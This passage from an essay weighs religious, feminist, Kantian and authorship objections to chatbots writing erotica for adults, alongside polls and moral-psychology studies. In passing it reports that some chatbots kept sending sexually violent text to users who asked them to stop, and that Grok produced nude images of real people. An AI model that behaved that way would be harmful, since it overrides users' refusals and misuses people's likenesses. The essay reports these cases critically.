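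The trial by Kirk and colleagues also supports the reply, because someone who keeps returning to a chatbot she likes less and less is a poor example of adult autonomy. That is a good reason to restrict companions designed to stop people leaving, whether or not they produce sexual content. It is a weak argument against Helen's story, because the story ends. Critics of the story would need evidence that explicit content itself makes people more dependent, and neither trial compared an explicit chatbot with a non-explicit one.

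## Why do some people hold that this content is wrong to produce at all?

The argument from autonomy shows at most that nobody should punish Helen for reading her story. Ruth can accept that and still think the story should not exist. Her reasons might come from religion, feminism, a view of human dignity or character, or a belief about a company's responsibility for what its system writes.

Most people who developed these arguments were thinking of films and photographs. Helen's story is a harder case for the arguments because it has no performers, its lovers are invented, and its only reader is an adult.

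### Religious arguments

The Roman Catholic Church has some of the most detailed official teaching on the subject. The American bishops' (USCCB) edition of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, a summary of Church doctrine, defines pornography as taking "real or simulated" sexual acts out of the partners' intimacy to show them to third parties. It condemns pornography for perverting the sexual act, which it says should be a gift between spouses. It also says pornography injures the dignity of everyone involved, "actors, vendors, the public", because each becomes an object of pleasure or profit, and that it draws them all into a fantasy world.

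Helen's story has no actors who could be injured, and its lovers are invented, so it exposes no real person's intimacy. This weakens the second ground, though it still applies to the seller and the reader. The other two grounds hardly change. Catholic teaching reserves sexual pleasure for marriage, and Helen is looking for it in a text. The fantasy may even be more absorbing when a chatbot plays one of the lovers.

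In *Create in Me a Pure Heart* (2025), a 2015 statement reissued with a new preface, the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops counts erotic literature, "certain romance novels" and computer-generated images as pornography. The bishops call pornography "always wrong", even when a married couple uses it together.

They also describe producing or using it as grave matter "by its object". In Catholic moral theology, the object of an act is what a person chooses to do, not the motive or the circumstances. A good motive or good circumstances cannot make an act right if its object is wrong. On this view, an age check and an off switch are only circumstances. They may prevent further wrongs, such as exposing a child to the story, but they don't make it right to write it for Helen.

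The bishops accept that art may include the sexual side of a relationship if this doesn't obscure the people as whole persons. A bishop could therefore tolerate a love scene in a serious novel but condemn a similar one written to arouse. OpenAI's exception for artistic contexts raises the same difficulty, because Helen may want a story that is both good and arousing.

Catholic teaching also condemns the producer separately from the user. The bishops hold that people who make and distribute pornography harm the common good by leading others to sin. Bishop Paul Loverde called producing, viewing and spreading pornography "objectively evil" in a pastoral letter excerpted in The Catholic Thing's *Bought with a Price* (2010), and rejected the idea that it is merely a private weakness. His letter describes images that exploit the body, so it applies better to Grok's pictures than to Helen's story.

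The bishops don't think a private setting solves the problem either. The USCCB's *Catechism* requires a "purification of the social climate" and holds that moral permissiveness rests on a mistaken idea of freedom. One private story barely affects that climate, but a famous company that offers such stories to every adult tells the public that they are an ordinary product, even if Omar and Ruth never switch them on.

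Recent Vatican documents on AI add a worry about simulated relationships. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) calls it immoral to use AI to deceive people in human relationships, "including the sphere of sexuality", and warns against replacing other people with technology that can only simulate a relationship. Helen isn't deceived, since she knows a machine wrote her story and its lovers don't exist. A user who comes to believe that Ani loves him is closer to what the Vatican had in mind.

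In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, Leo XIV (2026) accepts that an artificial imitation of friendship or love can be "at times genuinely helpful", but he warns that people may gradually lose the desire for real relationships. This is a claim about harm to users, which good studies could support or weaken.

Some Protestants have directly condemned the use of AI for sex. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published a statement of principles on AI. Its article on sexuality denies that the pursuit of sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI, and says that AI should not intrude on sex between husband and wife or substitute for it. Because the article covers development as well as use, it applies to OpenAI's engineers as well as to Helen, regardless of her circumstances. But taken literally, it also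 counts against a married couple who ask a chatbot how to enjoy sex more, and many Protestants would see nothing wrong with that.

Muslims who object can appeal to several verses of the Qur'an. One passage contains the command that believing men and women lower their gaze and guard their chastity. This applies most naturally to looking at people, and Helen's story contains nobody to look at. Another verse contains a warning of punishment for those who love to see indecency spread among believers. It comes from a passage about a slander against Aisha, the Prophet Muhammad's wife, but Muslims commonly apply it to pornography. A third verse contains the command not to help one another in sin. It applies most directly to the company, because someone who thinks it sinful for Helen to read erotica will also think it wrong to write it for her.

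A liberal can reply that laws should not rest on doctrines many citizens reasonably reject. This is a good answer to the Catechism's demand that civil authorities prevent the production of pornography, but it doesn't show that the doctrine is false or that a company should ignore it.

Both traditions also have their own reasons for restraint in policing vice. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, still an authority for Catholics, argued that human law should not forbid every vice, but mainly the serious ones that hurt others. The Muslim jurist al-Ghazali held that the duty to forbid wrong doesn't entitle anyone to spy on what people do in private. Both arguments are a better defense of Helen than of the company. American law similarly distinguishes between possessing obscene films privately and selling them.

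Some Catholics think their bishops put too little emphasis on exploitation. A writer in America, a Jesuit magazine, criticised the bishops' statement for dwelling on lust and masturbation while mentioning child pornography and sex trafficking only in passing, in its section on related sins. The writer agreed that objectifying other people is wrong. A Catholic who cares mostly about exploitation has much less reason to object to Helen's story, because it exploits no performer.

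### Dignity and character

A person doesn't have to be religious to think that pornography treats people as instruments. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, whether in ourselves or in others. He thought sexual desire tends to make us do this, because we want another person's body for pleasure and may lose interest in them once we are satisfied. Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, similarly taught that using a person is the opposite of loving them.

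These arguments are powerful when a film company pays a desperate woman to perform, but much weaker when the woman is invented, because a fictional character has no purposes for anyone to ignore. An objector could instead use Kant's point about how we treat ourselves and say that Helen treats her own body as a tool for pleasure. But people also eat cake and take hot baths purely for pleasure, so the objector has to explain why sexual pleasure is different.

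The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum questions whether treating someone as an object is always wrong. Her essay *Objectification* (1995) distinguishes seven meanings of the word, including using someone as a tool, denying their autonomy, and treating them as interchangeable. She argues that some of these can be harmless, or even a wonderful part of sex, between people who respect each other in the rest of their lives. For example, someone can use a lover's stomach as a pillow and still treat him as a person. Similarly, Helen's two lovers could desire each other's bodies on every page and still respect each other.

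The other secular argument concerns character and has two versions, which people often confuse. The first is that erotica changes how its users later behave. The preface to the bishops' statement, for example, claims that AI-generated images can gratify a consumer's every whim and create habits that make real love harder. This is a harm objection, so it needs evidence about what happens to users. It may be true, but neither of the randomised trials of chatbots tested erotica.

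The second version needs no such evidence. Aristotle thought that a good person both does the right things and enjoys them. Suppose a man spends his evenings reading detailed stories about torture, enjoys the victims' pain, and is kind to everyone he meets. Many people would still think something was wrong with him. If they are right, a pleasure can be bad even when it harms nobody, and it makes no difference that the victims are invented or that he reads alone.

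This argument is strongest against the violent sexual fiction that Grok's published instructions allowed. It has little force against a story in which two adults love each other. To condemn that story, an objector has to show that enjoying it is bad, and the most developed arguments for that are religious ones about marriage.

A natural reply is that people may enjoy dark sexual fantasies without approving of what they depict, just as readers of crime fiction enjoy murders on the page without approving of murder. The objector can answer that a detective story doesn't make its readers want to kill anyone, whereas pornography is meant to produce real desire. But people can be aroused by a fantasy without wanting it to happen, and many have fantasies they would hate to live out.

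Producing this content may also corrupt the people who make it. A film director, for example, could learn to ignore an actor's distress. Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, and if so, a language model has no character to corrupt. The people at risk are the staff who write training examples and review the output. If the work upsets or coarsens them, it harms identifiable people, and a company could reduce that harm by using volunteers or limiting their hours.

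### Feminist arguments

The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who titled a 1984 essay *Not a Moral Issue*, objects to pornography on grounds of power rather than morals or good taste. She argues that pornography makes the domination of women sexually exciting, that men learn from it what women are for, and that the resulting inequality then seems natural. She therefore considers pornography a practice of discrimination, like a rule that keeps women out of a job, and not just an opinion about women.

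In 1983 Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin drafted a law that would let women sue over pornography. They defined it as the "graphic sexually explicit subordination of women", in pictures or in words, and listed features such as depictions of women enjoying rape or humiliation. Women could sue if someone had coerced them into performing, forced pornography on them, or attacked them because of it. They could also sue people who made or sold it, and a woman could bring that kind of claim on behalf of women generally.

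Indianapolis adopted a version of this law in 1984, and a federal appeals court struck it down the following year in *American Booksellers Association v. Hudnut*. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate subordination. But he thought this only showed how powerful pornography is as speech, and he held that the government may not ban speech because it disapproves of how that speech presents women.

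Some of MacKinnon's evidence came from women who said they had been forced to perform. That part of her case does not apply to a written story about invented people. The rest could still apply, because her definition of pornography covers words and she is concerned with what the material does to women as a group. One private story could hardly affect the position of women, but a chatbot could write millions of them, and its writing will reflect the erotica it was trained on, including any contempt for women in it.

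MacKinnon's is an unusual harm objection because nobody could name a particular woman whom Helen's story injured. MacKinnon says that pornography makes women worse off, and she would have no complaint if that were false, whereas Ruth would still object.

MacKinnon's argument also applies to different stories than the Catholic one does. She distinguished pornography from sexually explicit material premised on equality. If the lovers in Helen's story treat each other as equals, MacKinnon's definition of pornography probably doesn't include it, however explicit it is, but the bishops would still condemn it.

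The philosopher Rae Langton, who had earlier turned Ronald Dworkin's own theory against pornography, tried to show how words could subordinate anyone at all. In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) she used J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker can do:

- She says something with a certain meaning.
- Her words have effects on people, for instance by frightening or persuading them.
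- She does something in saying them, as when a minister marries a couple by pronouncing them married.

Langton's claim is about the last of these. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that black people could not vote, his words ranked them as inferior, made discrimination against them legitimate, and took away a power they should have had. This went beyond describing their low status or leading others to lower it. Langton argues that pornography may do the same to women. She adds that it may also silence them, because if men learn from it that a woman's "no" is part of the game, she can say the word without succeeding in refusing.

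A speaker needs authority to do such things. An umpire can put a player out by calling him out, but a spectator can't. Langton recognised that her argument depends on whether pornography has this authority, at least for the men and boys who learn about sex from it.

The chatbot seems to have little of that authority in Helen's case because she tells it what to write, just as an umpire would have little authority if he gave whatever decision the players asked for. ChatGPT may have more authority with a young man who asks it for facts about sex and later for a story, because he may trust both answers. Even then, the problem would be stories that present women as inferior, which a company could train its model not to write.

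The philosopher Jennifer Saul raised a further difficulty in *Pornography, Speech Acts and Context* (2006). What a sentence does depends on who uses it, to whom and in what situation. She argued that a work of pornography is therefore not in itself an act of subordination, although somebody may use it to subordinate. The woman who ordered the story seems unlikely to be subordinating anyone by reading it in private.

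Other feminists oppose the whole approach. When the Indianapolis case was on appeal, the Feminist Anti-Censorship Taskforce told the court that the law would revive the old idea that sex degrades women and that they need protection from it. It also argued that explicit material can help women explore their own desires. This argument applies especially well to written erotica, since women write and read so much of it. Helen is asking for a story to her own taste, and it would be odd to tell her that the story subordinates her without asking what is in it.

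### Is the company the author?

People who object to production can argue that when a chatbot turns a user's one-line request into a 2,000-word story, the company that built the chatbot is the story's author, or at least its co-author, and shares whatever blame an author would deserve. The chatbot generates nearly all of the words, whereas a website that stores a story written by a user only hosts it.

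Leo XIV similarly compares developers to artists and writers, who must consider the values their work conveys. He writes that developers must take the values in their systems seriously and make sure that what they cultivate is "a genuine good". He also denies that AI is morally neutral, since every tool reflects its designers' choices, and he assigns responsibility to everyone from the designers to the users. He is writing about AI in general, but a Catholic could fairly easily apply his reasoning to erotica.

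Similarly, in American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most liability for information that somebody else provides. Under the Act, anyone responsible, even "in part", for creating information is also a provider of it. So Helen's contribution to the story doesn't by itself make the company a mere host.

Catholic moral theology offers a way to judge how much a company shares in the act of producing erotica. A person cooperates formally in a wrong if he shares the wrongdoer's intention, and only materially if he supplies something the wrongdoer uses. A paper mill that sells to a publisher of erotica cooperates materially, and at some distance. A company whose general writing tool sometimes lets a sex scene through could claim the same excuse. But OpenAI's engineers had to retrain a model that avoided sexual content, and a company that does this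 in order to sell erotica intends the stories to exist.

This argument applies whether or not the story has a performer, and even if the reader is an adult who keeps it to herself. But if nothing is wrong with Helen's story, nothing is wrong with being its author. Anyone who blames the company must therefore first show, on religious or other grounds, that the story is bad.

Defenders can also deny that a company authors each story as a novelist does, since nobody at OpenAI would read Helen's story before she did. But this shows only that the company decides about stories in bulk. A stronger reply is that even a true author need not endorse what the characters do, since a novelist can write a murderer's speech without recommending murder.

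### Which safeguards answer which objections

The table sets these arguments beside three common harm objections. It assumes that each safeguard works as intended.

| Objection | Age check | Off by default | Text only | No real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors will see it | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| It abuses someone's likeness | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Adult users become dependent | No | Partly | No | No |
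| It uses performers as instruments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| It subordinates women | No | No | No | Partly |
| Enjoying it is bad in itself | No | No | No | No |
| Sexual pleasure belongs in marriage | No | No | No | No |
| The company is the author of a wrong | No | No | No | No |

"Text only" is rated "mostly" for likenesses because a chatbot can still write an explicit story about a named celebrity. "No real people" is rated "partly" for subordination because it would keep real women out of the material, but men might still learn from it to see women as subordinate.

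A company could do more about subordination by restricting content, for example by refusing to write stories in which a woman's refusal turns out to be consent. Some women enjoy those stories and would resent the rule, but it would still allow Helen's. A similar rule would help someone who objects only to cruel pleasures, but only a ban on all erotica would help someone who thinks all of it is wrong.

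### What campaigners and Microsoft objected to

Most public critics of the OpenAI and xAI plans gave reasons listed at the top of the table. RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, objected to Grok's video tool because users could make nude images of real people. *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Megan Cutter, RAINN's head of victim services: "No one should have their likeness weaponized against them." This objection doesn't apply to sexual content about fictional characters.

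The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which asked for strict age checks on Grok's companion Ani, is harder to classify. It was called Morality in Media until 2015. NCOSE's *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024) had already attacked OpenAI for "shockingly" considering a change to its rule against NSFW content. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine launches 'Spicy Mode' for AI‑generated adult videos* (2025), the group's complaints about the spicy setting concerned deepfakes, the misuse of people's likenesses, and weak age checks.

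When Altman announced erotica for adults, NCOSE (2025) called on OpenAI to reverse the plan. Its executive director, Haley McNamara, called age verification "a good step" but said that sexualised chatbots had "documented harms to adults as well". She described them as "data-harvesting tools" that keep users hooked and make them emotionally dependent. She also said that other chatbots had sent sexually violent text to users who had asked them to stop.

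McNamara cited research linking romantic or sexual AI tools to more depression and lower life satisfaction, especially among young men. Crossmap's *Erotica's addition to ChatGPT draws concerns over mental health risks* traces this to a study in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* that used a large national sample. A survey of that kind can show that unhappy men use these tools more, but not that the tools caused their unhappiness.

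Nearly everything in her statement is a harm objection. The exception may be its ending, where she said OpenAI should pause any plans for "this so-called 'erotica'" and focus on "building something positive for humanity". That sounds as if she would see little value in erotica even if it were safe, though she didn't argue for this. Two weeks later, the group again asked for something narrower. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) called on the three companies to copy Character.AI, which had announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.

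The investor Mark Cuban warned Altman that the plan would "backfire. Hard", because parents would not trust the age checks and would send their children to other chatbots. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes Altman's remark as a response to critics such as Cuban and NCOSE. But the remark didn't address their main objections. Cuban was concerned about children and customers, and NCOSE had talked mostly about mental health. Neither had asked OpenAI to police anyone's morals, and defending adult freedom doesn't show that an age check works.

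Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, took a different course on erotica. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said at a conference in October 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI, its AI chief is slamming*). He described avatars and the "sexbot, erotica direction" as "very dangerous" and said that "we should be making conscious decisions to avoid those kinds of things".

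Suleyman didn't call erotica immoral. Rogelberg connects his remarks to an earlier warning that AI systems imitating people are harder to regulate and less likely to serve human interests. That worry applies much more to Ani, who acts like a jealous girlfriend, than to a story whose characters never speak to Helen. Still, Microsoft refused to provide any erotica, as Ruth wants every company to do. Suleyman didn't ask other companies to refuse, and said they "will build that."

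## How many people object, and how firm are their objections?

Polls show that many people disapprove of pornography and of erotic chatbots, but most have not spent years thinking about their objections, as bishops, philosophers and campaigners have. Pollsters have hardly ever asked about a chatbot that writes explicit fiction about invented adults for an adult who wants it.

Someone who says she dislikes adult-content modes may mean that she wouldn't use them, that they are immoral, or that they should not be allowed. Omar only means that he wouldn't use them. Ruth thinks they are immoral and wants companies to refuse to offer them. People can also think something is immoral and use it anyway. In 2019 the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and the sociologist Samuel Perry reviewed research on people who watch pornography while believing it is wrong.

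### "I would not use it"

On 16 October 2025, two days after Altman promised erotica, YouGov asked 5,484 American adults about AI companions in *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025). Some 81 per cent chose an answer that was almost certainly "definitely not", judging by the order of answers in a matching YouGov question. About 6 per cent thought they could have such a relationship or already had one.

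YouGov surveyed 1,082 adult American citizens in April for *AI Usage* (2026). Of these, 78 per cent said they could definitely not have a romantic relationship with an AI companion, but only 59 per cent said the same about a deep emotional bond.

These questions are about a relationship with a companion, which is closer to Ani than to Helen's story. Someone who reads romance novels could truthfully answer "definitely not" and still ask ChatGPT to write a love scene. The answers also don't show what people want for others, since someone who doesn't want a companion may not mind if other people have one.

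### "It is immoral"

In May 2026, a majority of Americans called pornography morally wrong, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. Zeale (2026) puts the figure at 64 per cent of 1,001 adults polled. A year earlier, 35 per cent had called it morally acceptable (Baptist Standard, *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*). Acceptance among political independents fell by 11 points between the two polls, but pornography was not one of the five behaviours for which Gallup found a significant fall overall.

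Pew Research Center got a lower figure with a different question. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that of 3,605 adults surveyed in March 2025, 52 per cent called viewing pornography morally wrong, 15 per cent called it morally acceptable, and 32 per cent said it was not a moral issue.

Gallup asks people to choose between "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong". Some people who find pornography tacky but don't think of it as a moral matter may choose "wrong", which could explain part of the 12-point gap. The polls were also 14 months apart, and Gallup's telephone interviews may encourage more respectable answers than Pew's survey panel does.

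Religion makes a large difference to the answers but doesn't account for all of them. Evans and Corichi found that 80 per cent of white evangelical Protestants called viewing pornography wrong, compared with 28 per cent of people without a religion and 11 per cent of atheists. Among Catholics the figure was 56 per cent, although their bishops call pornography "always wrong". Women were more likely than men to call it wrong (58 per cent compared with 47), and people over 65 were much more likely to than people under 50. Among Democrats, 58 per cent of those aged 65 and over called it wrong, twice the share of those in their thirties and forties.

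Pew also asked people in 25 countries about nine behaviours, including viewing pornography, according to Gervasini in *Pew report examines how people rate fellow citizens’ morals*. Americans were in the middle on most of the nine, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026). That makes it less likely that the American figures reflect an unusually censorious country, though pornography may be an exception. Women also tend to condemn pornography more than men in Pew Research Center's international results.

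Both pollsters asked about "pornography", which probably made most people think of films and pictures with real performers. Some who condemned it might not mind an explicit story. Respondents were also judging pornography or its viewers, whereas Ruth's complaint is about the company that makes it.

### "It should not be allowed"

The poll closest to Ruth's objection predates Altman's announcement. The polling firm Morning Consult conducted ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) in February 2025 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Morning Consult asked 2,076 registered voters whether they agreed that it was acceptable for technology companies to offer chatbots that form "romantic or erotic relationships with users". Sixty-one per cent disagreed, including 43 per cent who disagreed strongly. Twenty-four per cent agreed, and the rest had no opinion.

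This question is at least about the company's conduct. But a voter who worries about lonely people falling in love with software would give the same answer as Ruth, even if he didn't object to erotica. The question also didn't limit the users to adults, and it came right after one about how much romantic chatbots concerned people, which may have encouraged disapproval.

In ARI's summary, 61 per cent found these products "unacceptable". That is a fair paraphrase, but someone who finds a product unacceptable may only think less of the company, without wanting a law against the product.

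Pollsters have asked more directly what AI tools should be allowed to do, but mostly in cases with an obvious victim. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), conducted in January during the scandal over Grok's images, 89 per cent of 1,133 adult citizens said AI tools should not be allowed to make sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent, and 92 per cent said the same about sexually explicit content of children. The April survey produced almost the same results. Neither survey's list of AI uses included sexual content about invented adults.

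The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want AI Safeguards by a 9 to 1 Margin* reports that 90 per cent of Americans would let families sue an AI company whose products contributed to harms such as the suicide or sexual exploitation of their child. Nearly everyone would therefore oppose an adult mode that put children at risk, but this finding doesn't show that they oppose adult modes in general.

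People can condemn something without wanting the authorities to act against it, and Gallup's May poll gives a rough idea of how many do. In that poll, 45 per cent said the federal government should be involved in promoting moral values, down from 60 per cent in 1996 (Gallup, 2026). If 64 per cent think pornography is wrong, roughly a fifth of Americans or more must think so without wanting the government to promote morality. Even those who want it to may have school lessons in mind, not a ban. Gallup also separates morality from legality in its question about pornography, telling people to give their moral view regardless of whether they think the behaviour should be legal.

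After OpenAI delayed its adult mode for the second time, the technology site HackerNoon ran a reader poll that addressed this objection almost directly. In the poll, *Is there any real reason for ChatGPT to have an “Adult Mode”?*, 30 per cent of 320 voters said AI platforms should not host adult content at all, 26 per cent said verified adults should have the option, 24 per cent didn't care, and 20 per cent wanted OpenAI to build more important features first. Anyone who visited the page could vote, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do show that indifference can be a common answer when a poll offers it as an option.

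The share of Americans who would object to Helen's story even if the safeguards were perfect is therefore unknown. It is probably well below 61 per cent, because that figure includes people whose worries are about children, loneliness or romance with machines. But even a minority could be tens of millions of people.

### What OpenAI's participants wanted

OpenAI ran its own exercise and published the results in *Collective alignment* (2025) on 27 August, seven weeks before Altman's promise. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

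OpenAI showed each participant 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the right response. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, explained their choices, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time on average. The disagreements were concentrated in a few areas, including political content and sexual or graphic content.

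OwnYourAI reports that a large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, which was more than OpenAI's Model Spec allowed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI put off allowing it. OpenAI adopted other proposals, including changes to its guidance on political content.

Both this support and the 61 per cent in the ARI poll could be accurate. OpenAI's participants judged particular answers to particular requests, while the voters judged a whole category of product, and one that involved relationships. The participants were also a small group who could read English, and OpenAI had chosen the prompts.

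OpenAI itself pointed out that participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance. Their support is therefore less useful for deciding whether to launch a product, but more relevant to the disagreement between Helen and Ruth, which is about whether erotica is still objectionable without those dangers.

Ranking the answers could not show how firmly someone like Ruth objected. If one of the four answers was a refusal, Ruth could rank it first, but so could someone who only slightly preferred it. OpenAI also focused on widely shared preferences, so a minority with a firm objection would have had little effect on the proposals. But the company collected participants' written reasons and released the data, which might show who objected on principle.

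### Judging an act that harms nobody

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias studied people who condemn an act even when it has no victim. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. The participants formed 12 groups of 30, divided by city, social class and age group (children or young adults).

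The interviewers told stories about acts that were offensive but apparently harmless. In one, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it, and in another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. The adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks and eats it. The interviewers asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether anyone should stop or punish the person. Most polls on AI erotica don't separate disgust, moral judgement and support for interference in this way.

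Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, considered them moral wrongs. Among these participants, being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than believing it was harmful. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt added that social class made more difference than the city, and that students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority (73 per cent) tolerated the man with the chicken.

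AI companies recruit heavily from universities like that one, so their staff may underestimate how many people share Ruth's way of judging. However, the study is more than 30 years old and didn't include people who build AI systems.

Haidt also reported that in 38 per cent of the 1,620 times participants heard one of these stories, they claimed that somebody was harmed, although he had written the stories to exclude harm. For example, some people said the family would get sick from the dog meat. On Haidt's interpretation, they condemned the act first and looked for a victim afterwards. If people do the same with erotica, some who cite loneliness or addiction would still object even if studies proved them wrong.

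But the harm people cite may also be their real reason for objecting. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) examined responses to a similar story, in which a brother and sister have sex once and suffer no ill effects. They found that many participants didn't believe the pair would be unharmed. People told to assume that an erotic chatbot makes nobody dependent may be just as sceptical. If so, it would be wrong to count their questionnaire answers as objections to a product they consider harmless.

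### Values that people refuse to trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term "protected values" in a 1997 paper. To identify these values, Baron and his colleagues typically describe an act, such as destroying a natural forest, and ask people to choose one of three responses: they don't object to it, they find it acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or they find it unacceptable however great the benefits. People who choose the last response hold a protected value against the act.

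Baron and Spranca proposed that such values come from rules about what one may do rather than from concern for the consequences, and their five experiments supported this. When people refused to trade a value, they also tended to think that the amount of damage mattered little, so that a small violation was about as bad as a large one. They cared about their own part in the act as well as its result, felt morally obliged to refrain, and became angry at the thought of a trade. They also tended to deny that any trade was necessary, for instance by doubting that the benefits were real.

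Suppose OpenAI told Ruth that its mild love stories would reduce the total amount of cruel material by drawing users away from Grok's violent ones. Someone who cared only about results might welcome that. If Ruth has what Baron and Spranca called a protected value, she will reply that OpenAI still shouldn't write the stories. She may also think one story is as wrong as a million, in which case a monthly limit for each user wouldn't satisfy her either.

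A protected value can concern only one's own conduct. An engineer may refuse to work on an adult mode and not care whether another company builds one. Ruth does care, so her goal is what Baron calls moralistic. In a 2003 article on political behaviour, he defined moralistic goals as goals for how other people should behave, regardless of what those people want for themselves. The term doesn't imply that Ruth is right or wrong. Baron contrasted these goals with altruistic ones, which aim to help others get what they want. Omar's goal is altruistic if he would like Helen to have her story because she wants it.

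Baron suggested that moralistic goals become prominent in politics because a single vote has almost no effect on the voter's own interests. The same is true of answering a poll. Even a person who might later want to use an erotic chatbot loses nothing by telling a pollster that no company should offer one.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what happens when somebody makes a forbidden trade. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. Others read that he had to choose between two sick boys. The researchers also varied whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

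Tetlock and colleagues found that people respected a hospital administrator more for taking his time when he had to choose which of two boys to save, but thought worse of him for hesitating between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. They call an exchange of something sacred for money a taboo trade-off. People who had merely thought about such exchanges also became more willing to do something virtuous, such as volunteering for an organ-donation campaign, as if to reassure themselves about what kind of people they were.

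If some people see sexual morality as sacred, OpenAI could offend them just by weighing erotica against revenue, whatever it decided. The investors who asked whether the profit justified the risk to the company's reputation made the kind of calculation that angered Tetlock's participants. But far more people see a child's life as sacred than see the absence of erotica that way, so the reaction to OpenAI might be far weaker.

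### When people look for exceptions

Baron questioned how seriously to take the refusals he had studied. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), he and Sarah Leshner took acts that participants said should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits, then asked the participants to think of situations in which the benefits would be great enough to justify the act. Participants often found one and gave up the absolute position.

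The exercise also affected answers to questions that don't ask about absolutes directly, which suggests that people weren't just correcting their wording. Participants would also accept a violation if it was unlikely or small compared with the benefit. Baron and Leshner concluded that many absolutes are strong opinions that people have not thought through, so someone who says "never" may not have imagined a case that would change her mind.

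Participants may have given way partly because a researcher had told them that exceptions might exist. A remote exception also doesn't make a value negotiable in practice. Ruth might agree that a chatbot should write an erotic story if a kidnapper would otherwise kill a hostage. Her objection would no longer be absolute, but it would still work as a veto, because no benefit OpenAI could realistically offer would come close to saving a life.

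Later experiments show that the same people could seem absolutist or attentive to consequences, depending on how researchers asked the question. Daniel Bartels and Douglas Medin (2007) used two procedures to study people with protected values about the environment. When the procedure drew attention to a harmful action, these people seemed less willing than others to cause a small loss to prevent a larger one. When it drew attention to the overall results, they were more sensitive than others to how much they could save.

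Other research has found vetoes that offers of money did not overcome. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed 601 Israeli settlers in the West Bank, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about possible peace deals. Each deal required a painful concession, for example over land or refugees' right to return, and some versions added a material benefit such as money. Among people who treated the issue as sacred, adding the benefit increased anger and support for violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims, reduced their opposition.

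The two results are compatible. Baron and Leshner let people search for their own exceptions, whereas Ginges and colleagues showed participants a deal that could look like a bribe. The settlers and refugees had also built their lives around the issue they were asked about, and few people have built their lives around the issue of erotica. An objector who has never thought much about chatbots may be easier to sway than the settlers and refugees were, while the bishops may be harder.

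### What a rating can't distinguish

Suppose Ruth gives ChatGPT's adult mode the lowest score on a seven-point scale. She could give that score for any of three reasons, or a mixture of them. She may think nothing could justify it. She may think it is very bad but accept it if it achieved something she values more, such as reliably keeping people away from websites that exploit performers. Or she may want to show what kind of person she is, or which community she belongs to. Such an answer can be sincere, but how strongly she gives it may depend on who is listening.

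A question with a "no matter how great the benefits" option can filter out people who already know they would accept a trade, but Baron and Leshner's results show that it can't reliably identify which of the others never would. Asking how strongly people disagree doesn't help much either. The 43 per cent of voters who strongly disagreed in the ARI poll may include some who would change their minds after five minutes' thought and others who never would.

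Nobody appears to have tested this for AI-generated erotica. We don't know how many of the people who reject it outright would still do so after looking for exceptions, or whether they would treat a love story differently from a nude picture. Some people on Helen's side may say that adults must always be free to read what they like, and they too might think of an exception if asked to look for one.

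## Should preferences about what other adults do count?

Suppose a hundred people have to decide together whether a chatbot may write erotica for adults. Thirty want access, which is worth 3 points to each. The other seventy object to anyone having it, and each would lose 2 points if the chatbot wrote it. These points are invented, since nobody has measured how much either side cares.

| Which preferences count | For access | Against access | Result |
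|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30 × 3 = 90 | 70 × 2 = 140 | Ban |
| Only personal preferences | 90 | 0 | Access |
| All, but one objector has a veto | 90 | Any number | Ban |

The hundred people want the same things in every row, and only the rule for counting changes.

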